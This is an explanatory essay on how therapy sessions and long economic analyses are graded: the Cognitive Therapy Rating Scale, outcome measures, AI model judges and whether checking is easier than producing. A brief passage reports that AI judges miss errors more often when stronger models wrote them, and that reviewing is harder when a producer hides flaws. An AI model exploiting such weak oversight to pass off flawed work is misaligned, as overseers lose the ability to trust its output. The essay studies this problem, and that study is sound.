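# Judging the quality of therapy sessions and long analytical writing when no automated test can settle it

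## What a therapy session and an economic analysis contain, and who grades them

A programmer can check code with a unit test, which compares a program's output with the right answer, and a mathematician can check a formal proof with a proof checker. No such test exists for an hour of psychotherapy or a long article arguing where inflation is heading, so people have to judge how good they are. Therapists have had a written scale for this since 1980, while economists mostly rely on editors, referees and the reactions of whoever pays for the analysis. The question has become pressing because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now produce both kinds of work in quantity, and their developers need grades to compare and train the models.

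### The course of a session

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured talking therapy that works on a client's thoughts and behaviour. A course typically lasts 10 to 20 weeks, with one hour-long session a week, according to Johns Hopkins Guides' *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (CBT)*. Therapist and client spend most of each session checking the client's gloomy beliefs against evidence.

The order of events varies little. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Starting an Evidence-Based Psychotherapy*, a leaflet for patients, gives typical timings for structured therapies in general. The client and therapist spend the first two to five minutes checking the client's mood and reviewing a short symptom questionnaire, and about as long agreeing on an agenda. They then spend five to ten minutes on the previous week's homework, 20 to 30 minutes discussing the agenda, and the last five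 to ten minutes on new homework. A CBT therapist also asks during the session whether the client follows the reasoning and how the session feels.

*Abe Therapy Session #10* (2018), a teaching role-play from the Beck Institute, a CBT training centre in Pennsylvania, illustrates the middle part. The institute's president, the psychologist Judith Beck, plays the therapist. Abe, who is recovering from severe depression, dreads a family barbecue because he expects his daughter's in-laws to think him lazy and irresponsible. Beck asks what evidence he has. He has none; he assumes that everybody thinks so. She asks in turn whether a friend he has just got back in touch with, the man who now gives him construction work, and his children thought that of him, and each time he says no. When she asks whether she thinks so herself, he replies, "No, but that's your job." They then rehearse the barbecue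 conversation twice, because Abe looked depressed the first time, and he writes down what he wants to remember.

Suppose a grader has to judge the recording of an hour-long session of the same kind, in which a depressed client believes "my friends find me a burden". The homework was to message two friends; the client wrote to one, who took three days to reply. The therapist asks how strongly the client holds the belief (80 out of 100), what the friends have done in the past month that supports or contradicts it, and what else might explain a slow reply. The client remembers that one of them recently asked for help with moving house, and lowers the rating to 55. The new homework is to invite a friend for a walk, write down the expected answer beforehand and compare it with the real one.

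### What a good session could mean

Graders may mean different things by a good session, and researchers have separate terms for them. *The Structure of Competence* (Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) defines *adherence* as whether the therapist provided the components that the treatment prescribes, and *competence* as how skilfully the therapist did so, adapting to the particular client. Together they make up *fidelity*. Competence presupposes adherence, because a therapist can't apply a technique well without applying it. In the invented session, asking for evidence about the friends counts towards adherence. The therapist shows competence by asking when the client can take the question in, rather than while the client is still in tears over the unanswered message.

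*Alliance* concerns the relationship between client and therapist. The usual definition comes from the psychologist Edward Bordin. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* summarises his model as a shared understanding of the goals, agreement on the tasks that lead to them, and a bond of trust. Therapy can have alliance without fidelity, or fidelity without alliance. A client may trust a therapist who never sets homework, for example, or stop believing in the treatment even though the therapist uses every prescribed technique. *Outcome* is separate from both and means what happens to the client's symptoms afterwards.

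### The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) is the most widely used instrument for scoring a CBT session. The Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* contains the form and the manual that Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, wrote for raters in 1980. A rater listens to or watches a whole session and scores it from 0 to 6 on each of 11 items. Six items cover general therapeutic skills: agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration, and pacing and efficient use of time. The other five cover conceptualisation, strategy and technique: guided discovery, focusing on key cognitions or behaviours, strategy for change, application of cognitive-behavioural techniques, and homework.

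For each item, the form describes performances that score 0, 2, 4 and 6. These descriptions are called anchors, and raters use the odd numbers for performances that fall between them. The anchors for guided discovery, which means helping clients reach a new view through questions instead of argument, are roughly as follows, with the invented session alongside.

| Score | Anchor, in paraphrase | How it might sound in the invented session |
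|---|---|---|
| 0 | The therapist debates, lectures or cross-examines, and forces a view on the client | The therapist insists that the friends obviously care and that the client is exaggerating |
| 2 | Too much persuasion, but supportive enough that the client does not seem to feel attacked | The therapist kindly lists reasons why the friends must care, and the client nods |
| 4 | Mostly guided discovery: examining evidence, considering alternatives, weighing pros and cons | The therapist asks what the friends have actually done, and what else could explain the slow reply |
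| 6 | Especially adept questioning, well balanced with other methods; the client draws the conclusions | The client brings up the request for help with the move, says what it implies, and suggests a way to test the belief |

Young and Beck illustrate the good version with a dieter who says she has no self-control because she accepted a piece of candy. The therapist asks how often she resisted during the week and how often she gave in, and she arrives at about 100 to 1. Young and Beck admit that the line between guiding and persuading is often fine. A therapist may be forceful and still score well, as long as the two seem to be collaborating rather than arguing. This leaves much to the rater's judgment. Late in the discussion of job applications in the Abe role-play, the therapist offers Abe several flattering conclusions about his character, and he answers that he doesn't know whether they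 follow but they sound good. A strict rater could call that persuasion, while a more generous one could call it encouragement for a man who habitually discounts anything in his favour.

In the CTRS manual, Young and Beck describe a "halo effect" as the most serious problem they have observed in raters, in which someone who thinks the therapist is good tends to score every item high. They suggest that raters note strengths and weaknesses while listening, before forming an overall impression. They also tell raters to score the strategy and technique items on what the therapist did during the session, regardless of whether the client actually changed.

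The maximum total is 66, and Goldberg and colleagues give 40 as the benchmark for competence. This threshold is a convention, and *An evaluation of the effect of an educational intervention*, a trial that trained Australian social workers, put it at 39. A total of 40 averages about 3.6 per item, between the points that the form labels "satisfactory" and "good". Because only the total counts, a therapist who scores 4 on ten items and sets no homework still passes. Even so, 40 is hard to reach. Goldberg and colleagues analysed data from 413 therapists learning CBT in a public mental health system, whose average total was 19.88 before training and 38.80 at the follow-up six months after it.

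Two revisions have confusingly similar names. *Manual of the Revised Cognitive Therapy Scale (CTS-R)* (James, Blackburn and Reichelt, 2001) describes the British version, which adds items on drawing out emotion and behaviour. *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised* (Miller, 2022) keeps the original 11 topics but replaces most of the descriptions with checklists of what the therapist did or did not do. The Beck Institute commissioned Miller's revision after 45 trained clinicians gave the same session nearly as many different scores.

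| Scale | Items | Points per item | Maximum | Usual pass mark | Pass mark as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRS (1980) | 11 | 0–6 | 66 | 40 | 61% |
| CTS-R (British, 2001) | 12 | 0–6 | 72 | 36 | 50% |
| CTRS-R (Beck Institute, 2022) | 11 | 0–3 | 33 | 22 | 67% |

### Who grades sessions

The first person to grade a therapy session is usually a supervisor. Therapists may not notice their own mistakes, because a client who feels pushed around will not always say so. Judith Beck (2021), in *Problems in Structuring Sessions*, therefore advises therapists to review a recording of the session and, better still, to have a colleague or supervisor review it too.

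Training courses use the same exercise as an examination. On the course described in the University of Exeter's *HI Handbook Cohort 17 2024* (2024), trainees submit recorded sessions with their own CTS-R ratings and a written reflection. A mark below 50% is a fail, and supervisors report separately. The handbook's guidance on written case reports notes that a good case need not have a good outcome, so the examiners separate the quality of the work from its result, as the CTRS does. For professional certification, the Beck Institute requires a score of at least 22 on the CTRS-R for a recorded session, which its rating committee scores. Applicants to the Academy of Cognitive and Behavioral Therapies' *Become a Certified CBT Therapist* programme submit a session recording and a written case.

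Clinical trials need graders so that, if a therapy fails, readers can tell whether the therapists actually delivered it. Monitors grade a sample because they can't listen to every session. In *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions*, the researchers picked one in five recorded sessions at random, and five raters with ten hours of training scored them on an adapted scale. In *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics*, an independent member of the trials unit selected 251 of 2,269 available sessions for rating on the CTS-R, and an outside expert rated 30 of those again. That trial required a score of at least 50% overall and at least 2 on every item, so a high total could not make up for missing homework.

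### The layers of an economic article

Macroeconomics is the study of whole economies, including their growth, employment, interest rates and prices. In an invented article of several thousand words, the author argues that core inflation, the rise in consumer prices excluding food and energy, will fall to 2.5% within a year because official rent figures lag new leases. The author reasons that the official figures cover all tenants, most of whom pay a rent they agreed some time ago, so lower rents for new tenants show up only gradually, as old leases come up for renewal. Housing weighs heavily in the core index, so cheaper new leases today should pull core inflation down later.

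An article like this has several layers, and a grader can praise one while rejecting another.

- **Reported data.** The author gives the latest core inflation rate, the official rent index and a private measure of rents on new leases. A reader with the sources can check each number.
- **Causal claims.** The author asserts that new leases drive the official figure after a delay, and that the delay accounts for most of the present gap. Published numbers bear on this but do not settle it, since other forces move rents too.
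- **The forecast.** Core inflation will be 2.5% within a year. Nobody can check that on the day of publication.
- **Judgement of what matters.** The author has built the case on rents and given wages, import prices and the central bank a paragraph each. Every sentence could be accurate and the emphasis still wrong.
- **Prose.** A reader has to be able to follow the argument, and to see where the author is sure and where guessing.

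The graders look at different layers. An editor decides whether to publish, and tends to ask whether the piece is clear, sound and worth a reader's time. Referees, the specialists whom academic journals consult, concentrate on data and causal argument. A client such as a pension fund cares about the forecast and the risks the author has singled out, because it may move money based on them. Ordinary readers show what they think by subscribing, sharing the article or giving up halfway. Economics has no widely used counterpart to the CTRS, and most of these graders never write down a score.

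*ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tasks for AI systems that search for sources and write financial research reports, built with help from more than 50 specialists at over 40 organisations. Of the 120 public tasks, 80 are questions with a checkable answer and 40 are assignments for a full report, each with two to five stated analytical objectives. For the reports, 80% of the score comes from criteria that financial experts wrote for that assignment, 10% from whether the cited pages support the statements attached to them, and 10% from how authoritative and recent the sources are. The citation check covers part of the data layer. Only the experts' criteria cover causal argument, emphasis and prose, and no part of the score depends on whether a forecast came true.

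### Why developers need the grades

Demand for AI-written analysis is already large. Li and colleagues started from 6,376 real requests that users had typed into research tools inside financial institutions. In mental health, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* describes a growing body of trials on older, purpose-built chatbots but few peer-reviewed results for those that run on language models. Asking users does not make up for the missing results, because a person can greatly enjoy talking to a therapy bot and show no reduction in symptoms, as the psychologist Robert Levenson points out in the same publication.

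Developers use grades to compare models, for example to check whether this year's model handles the client who feels like a burden better than last year's did. They also use grades in training, where the model writes several responses to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training in particular requires grades far faster than people can supply them. Goldberg and colleagues used 31 doctoral-level experts to produce 1,264 ratings, with one rater per session. Before starting, each rater had to score five recordings in a row to within one point of a reference score on every item. If the recordings were close to an hour long, listening alone took nearly a thousand hours or more.

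Developers have therefore turned to the *model judge*, a language model instructed to grade or compare outputs. Research papers also call it an "LLM-as-a-judge" or an "autograder". Li and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the experts' criteria and had it score each of their reports against them and justify every score.

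## What an automated test needs, and which conditions fail here

Verifying an output means establishing whether it meets a given standard. An automated test does this by a fixed procedure that requires no opinion about quality. A proof checker, for example, confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. A model judge also works without a human present, but its score is more like a supervisor's opinion than a unit test result, and it can be wrong even when the software runs exactly as intended.

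### Five conditions for an easy check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) proposes that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do the task. He calls this "verifier's law" and lists five conditions that make verification easy: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at the same time, the result tracks real quality closely and with little noise, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

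The task of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size meets all five conditions. Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on it by generating and testing candidates. Anyone can check that the small hexagons fit and rank the attempts by the size of the outer one.

As evidence for the law, Wei points out that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI systems have solved most of these benchmarks. But Wei adds that a benchmark that didn't meet the conditions would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore picked these tasks partly because they were easy to check, so the results are weak evidence about how slow progress must be on tasks that are harder to check.

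Mathematics fits the law well. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model in November 2026. According to the article, the proof was about 17 million lines of code, which nobody could read through, but the developers of the proof checker Lean confirmed it a day after the announcement. One person can listen to the invented session about the friends, or read the invented article about rents, in an hour or so, yet no program can confirm that either is good.

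| Condition | The session about the friends | The article about rents |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | Fails: trained raters disagree about how good a session is | Holds for published figures; fails for emphasis and causal argument |
| Speed | Fails: listening takes an hour, and symptoms take weeks to change | Figures take minutes, a close reading takes hours, the forecast takes a year |
| Scale | Fails for human raters, who hear one recording at a time | Fails for human readers; a program can check figures in bulk |
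| Low noise | Fails: the score depends on the rater, and recovery on much besides the session | Fails: a forecast can come true for reasons the author never mentioned |
| Graded reward | Holds in form: a CTRS total runs from 0 to 66 | Holds in form: an editor can rank articles, and the error in the forecast is a number |

A model judge meets some of these conditions. It can process a transcript in seconds, thousands of copies can run at once, and it will return a number on any scale. Agreed truth and low noise are still missing, and more computing power doesn't supply them. The Beck Institute's 45 clinicians disagreed with one another even though they had a written scale to follow. Graded reward is not fully secure either, because the order of two scores can depend on how the scale weights different skills. If one session scores 41 and another 38, the first therapist may have set homework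 while the second asked better questions.

Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* (2025) gives a shorter list of conditions for tasks that an AI system can practise: the system can start again from the same point, it can make many attempts, and an automated process can reward each one. Wei's list doesn't include the first condition, which matters for therapy. A model can attempt the same coding problem ten thousand times, but a client who has just lowered their rating of a belief from 80 to 55 can't go back to 80 so that the therapist can try a different question. Developers can reset a simulated client, but it has no real depression for therapy to treat.

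### Five ways of being hard to verify

A task can be hard to verify for several largely unrelated reasons. The LessWrong forum post *benchmarking real work* calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear, or if the goal is clear but it is hard to check whether somebody reached it. We need a finer division for the session and the article because the difficulties have different remedies.

Checking may be slow. Wei observes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Tracing forty figures in the article to their sources might take an afternoon. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the cost of automating work keeps falling, while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time and to the wait for feedback. But once somebody has written the answer key to a mathematics contest, or a good set of test cases for a programming problem,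 each later check is quick. A developer could similarly assemble the official rent and inflation series once and compare hundreds of articles with them. Nobody can write such a key for the therapy session, because what the therapist should say next depends on what this client has just said.

Results can also come too late. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Nearly everybody will agree on whether the forecast of 2.5% core inflation was right, but only in a year, which is far too slow for a developer who wants to score thousands of attempts a day.

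People still disagree about the standard even when they all have the facts. Two supervisors may hear the same recording, and one may think a depressed client needed the half hour of weighing evidence, while the other would have spent longer on the client's loneliness. A pension fund may value the article for naming the main risk to its bonds, and a journal referee may dismiss it because the author never ruled out other explanations for the gap between official and new rents.

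Some of the evidence in a therapy session is private. The recording captures the client lowering their rating of a belief from 80 to 55, but only the client knows whether the belief weakened. The client may have given a lower number because the therapist seemed to hope for one. A questionnaire afterwards helps, but it is another report from the same person, and a rater still can't observe the feeling itself. This is much less of a problem for the article, because its data and reasoning are on the page.

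The last difficulty is that some of the relevant facts concern what would have happened otherwise. If the client feels better three weeks later, the session may have helped, or the improvement may be due to a call from the friend. A different session might also have helped more. Clinical trials compare groups of patients, so researchers can estimate a treatment's average effect, but not what one session did for one person. The article's central causal claim has the same problem. If old leases account for most of the present gap, then official rent inflation would be much lower if tenants renewed faster, but there are no official figures for what it would be in that case.

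More money and faster graders make checking easier, and delayed results eventually arrive. But none of this will make the supervisors agree or show how the client would have done with another therapist.

### Human judgement or the world as ground truth

The economist Tom Cunningham (2023), in *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication*, offers another way to divide the properties a grader may care about. An *internal* property depends only on the content of a message, such as whether a photograph shows nudity or a joke is funny. An *external* property depends on some fact outside the message, such as whether a claim is true or who wrote the message. Cunningham's *LLM verification* (2025) describes the difference in terms of ground truth, meaning whatever finally decides whether a grade is correct. The ground truth for internal properties is human judgement, which is easy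 to obtain, while for external properties it lies in the world and is hard to obtain.

Many questions about the two examples are clearly internal or external. Readability is internal to the article, and whether the therapist sounded impatient is internal to the recording. Whether rents on new leases slowed, whether inflation reaches 2.5%, and whether the client recovers are external.

Overall quality is harder to classify. A CTRS rater scores a session from the recording alone, as if competence were internal. But a session that nearly every rater admires could still have done the client no good, whereas a joke is funny if nearly everyone finds it funny. Training courses and clinical trials pay for expert ratings because they expect the ratings to indicate more than the raters' approval. Cunningham similarly lists whether a joke is funny as easy to verify and whether an academic paper is of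 high quality as hard to verify.

Human judgement is also inconsistent, even where it can serve as ground truth. Cunningham notes that the same rater may judge differently from one occasion to the next, so a perfect classifier could not match human raters every time. Language models make polished writing easy to produce, so polish is a poorer sign of quality than it was.

### Why passing every check is not enough

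These distinctions support an argument that no automated test can settle how good the session or the article is.

1. An automated test settles whether an output is good only if somebody can state a standard exactly enough for a program to apply it, and only if meeting that standard amounts to being good.
2. Whether the session or the article is good depends partly on things that experts contest, that only the client can feel, or that concern what would have happened otherwise.
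3. A program with the transcript or the text has no direct access to these things. It can test only for something that stands in for them, such as a lower belief rating or a paragraph on wages.
4. Whether the stand-in goes together with real quality is a further question, which people have to answer by judgement or by waiting for results.

The first premise applies even to mathematics. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures what the mathematician meant to prove. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out this limit. Mathematicians can usually inspect the statement and agree about it, even when the proof is long. In therapy, the equivalent step would be agreeing on what makes a session good, which is most of the problem.

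The third premise is the easiest to attack, because a future program might predict from a transcript, with great accuracy, how the client will feel in three months. Such a program would be very useful, but its developers could show that it was accurate only by comparing its predictions with what clients later reported, so the fourth premise would still apply. The argument rules out settling the matter by automated test, but automated tests can still supply evidence.

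A serious objection is that automated tests could supply much of the evidence, because large parts of both outputs are checkable. A program can compare each figure in the article with the official series, open each cited page and redo the arithmetic. It can also establish from a transcript whether the therapist set an agenda, asked about the messages to the two friends, took a belief rating before and after, and gave new homework. Cunningham predicts that documents of all kinds will come with a list of properties that language models have verified: accurate factual claims, consistent logic, a novel central idea and readable writing. If developers keep dividing the work into smaller pieces, perhaps nothing will need an overall judgement.

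*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a field "witness-admitting" if a wrong answer contains an error that somebody can demonstrate from a short excerpt. A reader who cannot confirm that a 50-page proof is entirely valid can often still check one allegedly faulty step. A misquoted rent index is an error of this sort, and so is a therapist's remark that the client is being silly. One such error can be enough to reject an output, but finding none does not prove that the output is good. The paper also says that subjective evaluation lacks the structure its method needs.

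An article could pass every such check and still be poor, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that core inflation is 3.3%, that housing makes up 40% of the index, and that the official rent figure is rising by 5% a year. Rents on new leases are rising much more slowly, so the author expects the official figure to slow to 3%. A slowdown of two percentage points in 40% of the index would lower core inflation by 0.8 points, to 2.5%. A program that checked the figures, citations and arithmetic would find no errors.

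The calculation works only if prices in the other 60% of the index keep rising at their present rate, about 2.2%. Suppose pay in service industries is accelerating and new tariffs are about to make imports more expensive. If that rate rises to 3.2%, core inflation ends the year at 3.1%, and most of the predicted fall disappears. The author has also quoted the private rent index with the sharpest slowdown and left out two others in which new rents are still rising quickly. None of the author's statements about the data is false. Cunningham observes that there are so many true claims that it is easy to collect many that together give a false impression. Anti-vaccination groups, for example, often post mainly true claims, but only those that reflect badly on vaccines.

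A developer could add a check for whether the author discusses wages. The article has a paragraph on wages, so it would pass. The next check would have to test whether one paragraph is enough, which depends on how much wages matter to inflation this year. To decide that, the checker has to do the economic analysis. A longer checklist may still make graders more consistent, but someone has to make the same judgement when choosing and weighting the items.

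The session can go wrong in the same way. The therapist sets the agenda, asks for evidence, discusses other explanations for the slow reply and assigns the walk. The client gives shorter and shorter answers and finally says 55 to close the subject. The transcript still contains every element the program checked for.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people can recognise good work they could not have done themselves. If this holds generally, a model judge could grade sessions that are better than any it could conduct, and the lack of an automated test would matter less. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, by the AI safety researcher Jan Leike, gives the example of smartphones, which are far easier to choose between than to build. Leike grants that cryptography has exceptions. For example, encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

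John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the intuition that checking a solution is easier than producing one to a question in computer science, whether P equals NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most experts believe that some of them are hard to solve. Wentworth objects that this comparison covers only problems selected because their solutions are easy to check. As a counterexample, he notes that anyone can write a program that eventually halts, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

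In the first reply to Wentworth's post, the researcher Paul Christiano answers that delegation rarely requires a verdict on every possible case. He argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that a customer who receives a program too tangled to assess can ask for a clearer one. Later replies discuss what a reviewer has to achieve. Reviewing is easy partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake, and it becomes much harder if the producer is trying to hide one. However, a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Marro and colleagues rely on this asymmetry, and it has the same limit here, because confirming the flaws that critics find does not establish that there are no others.

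Experiments with language models give some support to the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one, though mostly on tasks unlike judging therapy sessions or long analytical writing. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three versions of this claim. The factual version compares answering "What is the capital of France?" with confirming that it is Paris. The computational version concerns problems such as those in NP. The aesthetic version concerns recognising great prose without being able to write it, and they note that these outputs are hard to measure objectively.

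Their own experiments cover facts. They trained eight open models on invented facts, and the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. When the researchers changed the answers, the models gave the new answer but often still confirmed the old one. A model judge that relied on memory could similarly confirm an outdated inflation rate in an article after the statistical office had revised it. Looking up the current figure would avoid this error.

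For writing, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define the gap between checking and producing so that they can measure it. A model writes several responses to a prompt and picks the one it ranks highest. The gap exists if the expected quality of its pick is higher than that of a single response:

*expected quality of the model's pick from N responses − expected quality of one response > 0*

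They tested this on short fiction with two small models, which compared their own stories in pairs and chose the story with the most wins. The chosen stories beat single attempts more than half the time even when the model had only two to choose from, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger model. The weakness is that a stronger language model, GPT-5.2, judged the quality. Strictly, the experiment shows only that the small models' choices agreed with GPT-5.2's. But human readers later preferred stories from a model trained on such choices, so the agreement probably reflects more than a quirk the models share.

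Work may also become harder to check as the people or models producing it improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, all now superseded, judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, where the researchers knew the correct answers. The judges rejected wrong answers much less often when a stronger model had written them. Zhou and colleagues expect this to extend to any field where correctness can be reliably defined. That is only partly possible for a long economic analysis, but the same problem could plausibly arise there. A strong model might quote the inflation rate correctly, where a weak one would get it wrong, but still give too little space to wages, which is harder to notice than a misquoted figure.

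Leike's smartphone example works because the buyer's preference is the standard. A reader can likewise decide whether the article was clear and worth the time, but the reader's preference has no bearing on what drives inflation. To judge whether the author weighed the causes correctly, a grader has to work out the causes, which is close to writing a competing article. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) considers such tasks, including translation, and calls it circular to have a second language model verify the first when checking is almost as hard as solving. Some aspects of therapy are also easier to grade than others. A supervisor may easily hear that a therapist is lecturing, even if the supervisor could not have run the session any better, but cannot tell from that which question would have helped this client more.

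## Judging by results in patients and in forecasts

Grading by outcome seems to avoid the need for judgement. A supervisor who can't tell from a recording which question would have helped the client can still find out weeks later whether the client got better. The forecast in the article about rents will also turn out right or wrong, however much space the author gave to wages.

The case for judging by results is strong. People go to therapy because they are depressed or frightened, and a well-structured session is only a means to getting better. If supervisors' ratings don't correlate with recovery, the ratings are in doubt. A therapist who never sets homework but whose clients reliably recover deserves more credit than a CTRS score would reflect. Readers of economic analysis want to understand the economy, and an author who understands it should be able to anticipate what happens next more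 often than someone who is guessing. Polished prose may win over an editor, but it doesn't affect whether the author's forecasts come true.

Therapy also has a measurable effect. Replication Index's *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?*, a reanalysis of earlier trials, puts the average benefit at about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores vary. Yet health services have often paid for treatment without checking the result, as former US congressman Patrick Kennedy complains in *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, an announcement by Limbic, which sells AI therapy software.

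### Symptom scores and forecast errors

The most common outcome measures in therapy are short questionnaires that clients fill in. The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms of depression. Clients rate how often each one has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Totals range from 0 to 27, and 10 or more usually counts as a sign of depression. The GAD-7 measures anxiety the same way, with seven items and a maximum of 21. Researchers compare average scores between groups or count how many people improved by an agreed amount.

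Some therapists and researchers collect these scores every week. In *Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish trial of two AI therapies for social anxiety, participants completed a 17-item anxiety questionnaire weekly and also rated their alliance with the AI. Weekly scores show a client's decline early enough to change the treatment. They are less useful for grading a particular session. A PHQ-9 covers two weeks, so if the client completes one a week after the session about the friends, half of the period it covers is before the session.

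For forecasts, the simplest score is the absolute error. If the author predicts core inflation of 2.5% and it turns out to be 2.9%, the error is 0.4 percentage points. Squaring the errors before averaging them penalises large misses more heavily. Probability forecasts need a different measure, usually the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An author who gives a 70% chance that inflation will fall below 2.8% scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

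A forecast's error means little without a comparison. Core inflation in the invented article starts at 3.3%. If it ends at 2.9%, the author's forecast is off by 0.4 points, but so is the forecast of a reader who assumed no change and read nothing about rents.

### Why one result is weak evidence

Many people get better without treatment, so a therapist can see a patient improve even if the therapy didn't help. Hlynsson and colleagues randomly assigned 102 adults to a psychodynamic AI therapy, a CBT AI therapy or a waiting list. After four weeks, ten of the 29 people on the waiting list who completed the questionnaire (34.5%) had improved by at least 30%, compared with 37.5% with the CBT version and 40.9% with the psychodynamic one.

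Part of such an improvement is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a client's PHQ-9 score varies between 11 and 17, with an average of 14. The client is most likely to look for help in a week when the score is 17, and the next score will probably be lower even if the therapist does nothing useful. Trials that admit only people who score above a cut-off are more likely to enroll them in such weeks.

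Events outside therapy can change everyone's scores at once. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, compared a chatbot called Kai with group therapy and a waiting list among distressed Israeli students in 2025. The trial took place during wartime, according to *ИИ-терапевт в кармане*, a Russian-language report by NEWSru.co.il. Their companion paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), gives each group's average anxiety scores. Over the 12 weeks, scores rose almost equally in group therapy (from 7.47 to 8.65) and on the waiting list (from 7.50 to 8.66), so group therapy probably neither raised nor lowered anxiety. Without the waiting list for comparison, it would have looked as though the therapy had made clients more anxious.

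A client can relapse after a good session. Suppose that the client who felt like a burden goes for the walk, finds that the friend is glad of the company, and loses their job a fortnight later. They stop sleeping, and their PHQ-9 score rises from 12 to 19. Judged by outcome, the session failed, even though the job loss changed nothing about what happened in the session and the score might have reached 23 without it. A bad session can likewise look good if the client's life happens to improve afterwards for other reasons.

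A war could likewise make a sound forecast fail. If growth in official rents slows to 3%, as the author argued, but a war closes a shipping route and other prices in the core index rise by 3.7% instead of 2.2%, core inflation ends at about 3.4%, and the author is wrong by 0.9 points. The forecast can also come true for reasons the author never considered. If official rents keep rising by 5% while a slump in demand cuts the rise in other prices to 0.8%, core inflation still comes out at 2.5%. The forecast would then have no error, even though the author's explanation was wrong.

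A grader can reduce this problem by checking the steps as well as the final number. The author predicted a path for official rents, and comparing it with the rent index would show that the argument was right in the war case and wrong in the slump case. This check only works if the author committed to the steps in advance. It also can't excuse every miss, because a careful author might have given a range or named the events that would upset the forecast. If an author blames every miss on outside events, the forecast isn't testable.

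### How many clients, and how many calls

Luck averages out over many cases, so we can grade a therapist or a forecaster by outcomes even when we can't grade a single session or article that way. The number of cases needed depends on how much the therapist or forecaster contributes to the result.

In therapy, that contribution is called the therapist effect. *Disentangling the Therapist Effect* (Janse, Geurtzen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as systematic differences among therapists in how effective they are. Researchers express it as the share of variance in clients' outcomes that is associated with which therapist they had. Baldwin and Imel's meta-analysis of 45 studies, cited in the review *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, put the share at 5%. The other 95% comes from the clients, their lives and errors of measurement.

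Averaging over *n* clients leaves the therapist's share as it is and divides the rest by *n*. The reliability of the average, meaning how closely it would agree with the same therapist's average over another set of clients, is therefore:

*reliability = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/n)*

With one client this is 0.05, close to no information. A common target is 0.8, and solving for *n* gives:

*n = 0.8 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.2) = 76 clients*

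A therapist who sees 25 clients a week for 15 weeks each would need most of a year to treat that many. The calculation also assumes that clients are assigned to therapists at random. In a real clinic, the most experienced therapist may get the most severely ill clients and so appear less effective.

The 5% figure is an average over varied studies, and in newer work it differs greatly between treatments. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* attributes to therapists 6% of the variance in depression as rated by clinicians, 8% as rated by patients, and 3% of the variance in general distress. On the clinicians' ratings, therapists accounted for 16% of the variance in psychodynamic therapy but only 2% in CBT. CBT is more standardised, which may leave less room for differences between therapists.

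| Therapist's share of outcome variance | Where that estimate applies | Clients needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | CBT, depression rated by clinicians | 196 |
| 5% | Average of 45 studies | 76 |
| 8% | Both therapies together, depression rated by patients | 46 |
| 16% | Psychodynamic therapy, depression rated by clinicians | 21 |

Data on real therapists roughly match this arithmetic. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* estimates a therapist effect of 5.8% among 61 therapists. Ten were significantly worse than average, eight were significantly better, and the other 43 could not be distinguished from average. Even a reliable ranking might not carry over to other work. In *Are some therapists more effective when they deliver one type of therapy*, Coyne, Constantino and Gaines (2026) studied 30 therapists who had each delivered both CBT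 and psychodynamic therapy, and found that 47% did at least slightly better with one of them.

These figures describe whole courses of treatment. One session is a tenth or a twentieth of a course, and it presumably contributes an even smaller share of the outcome.

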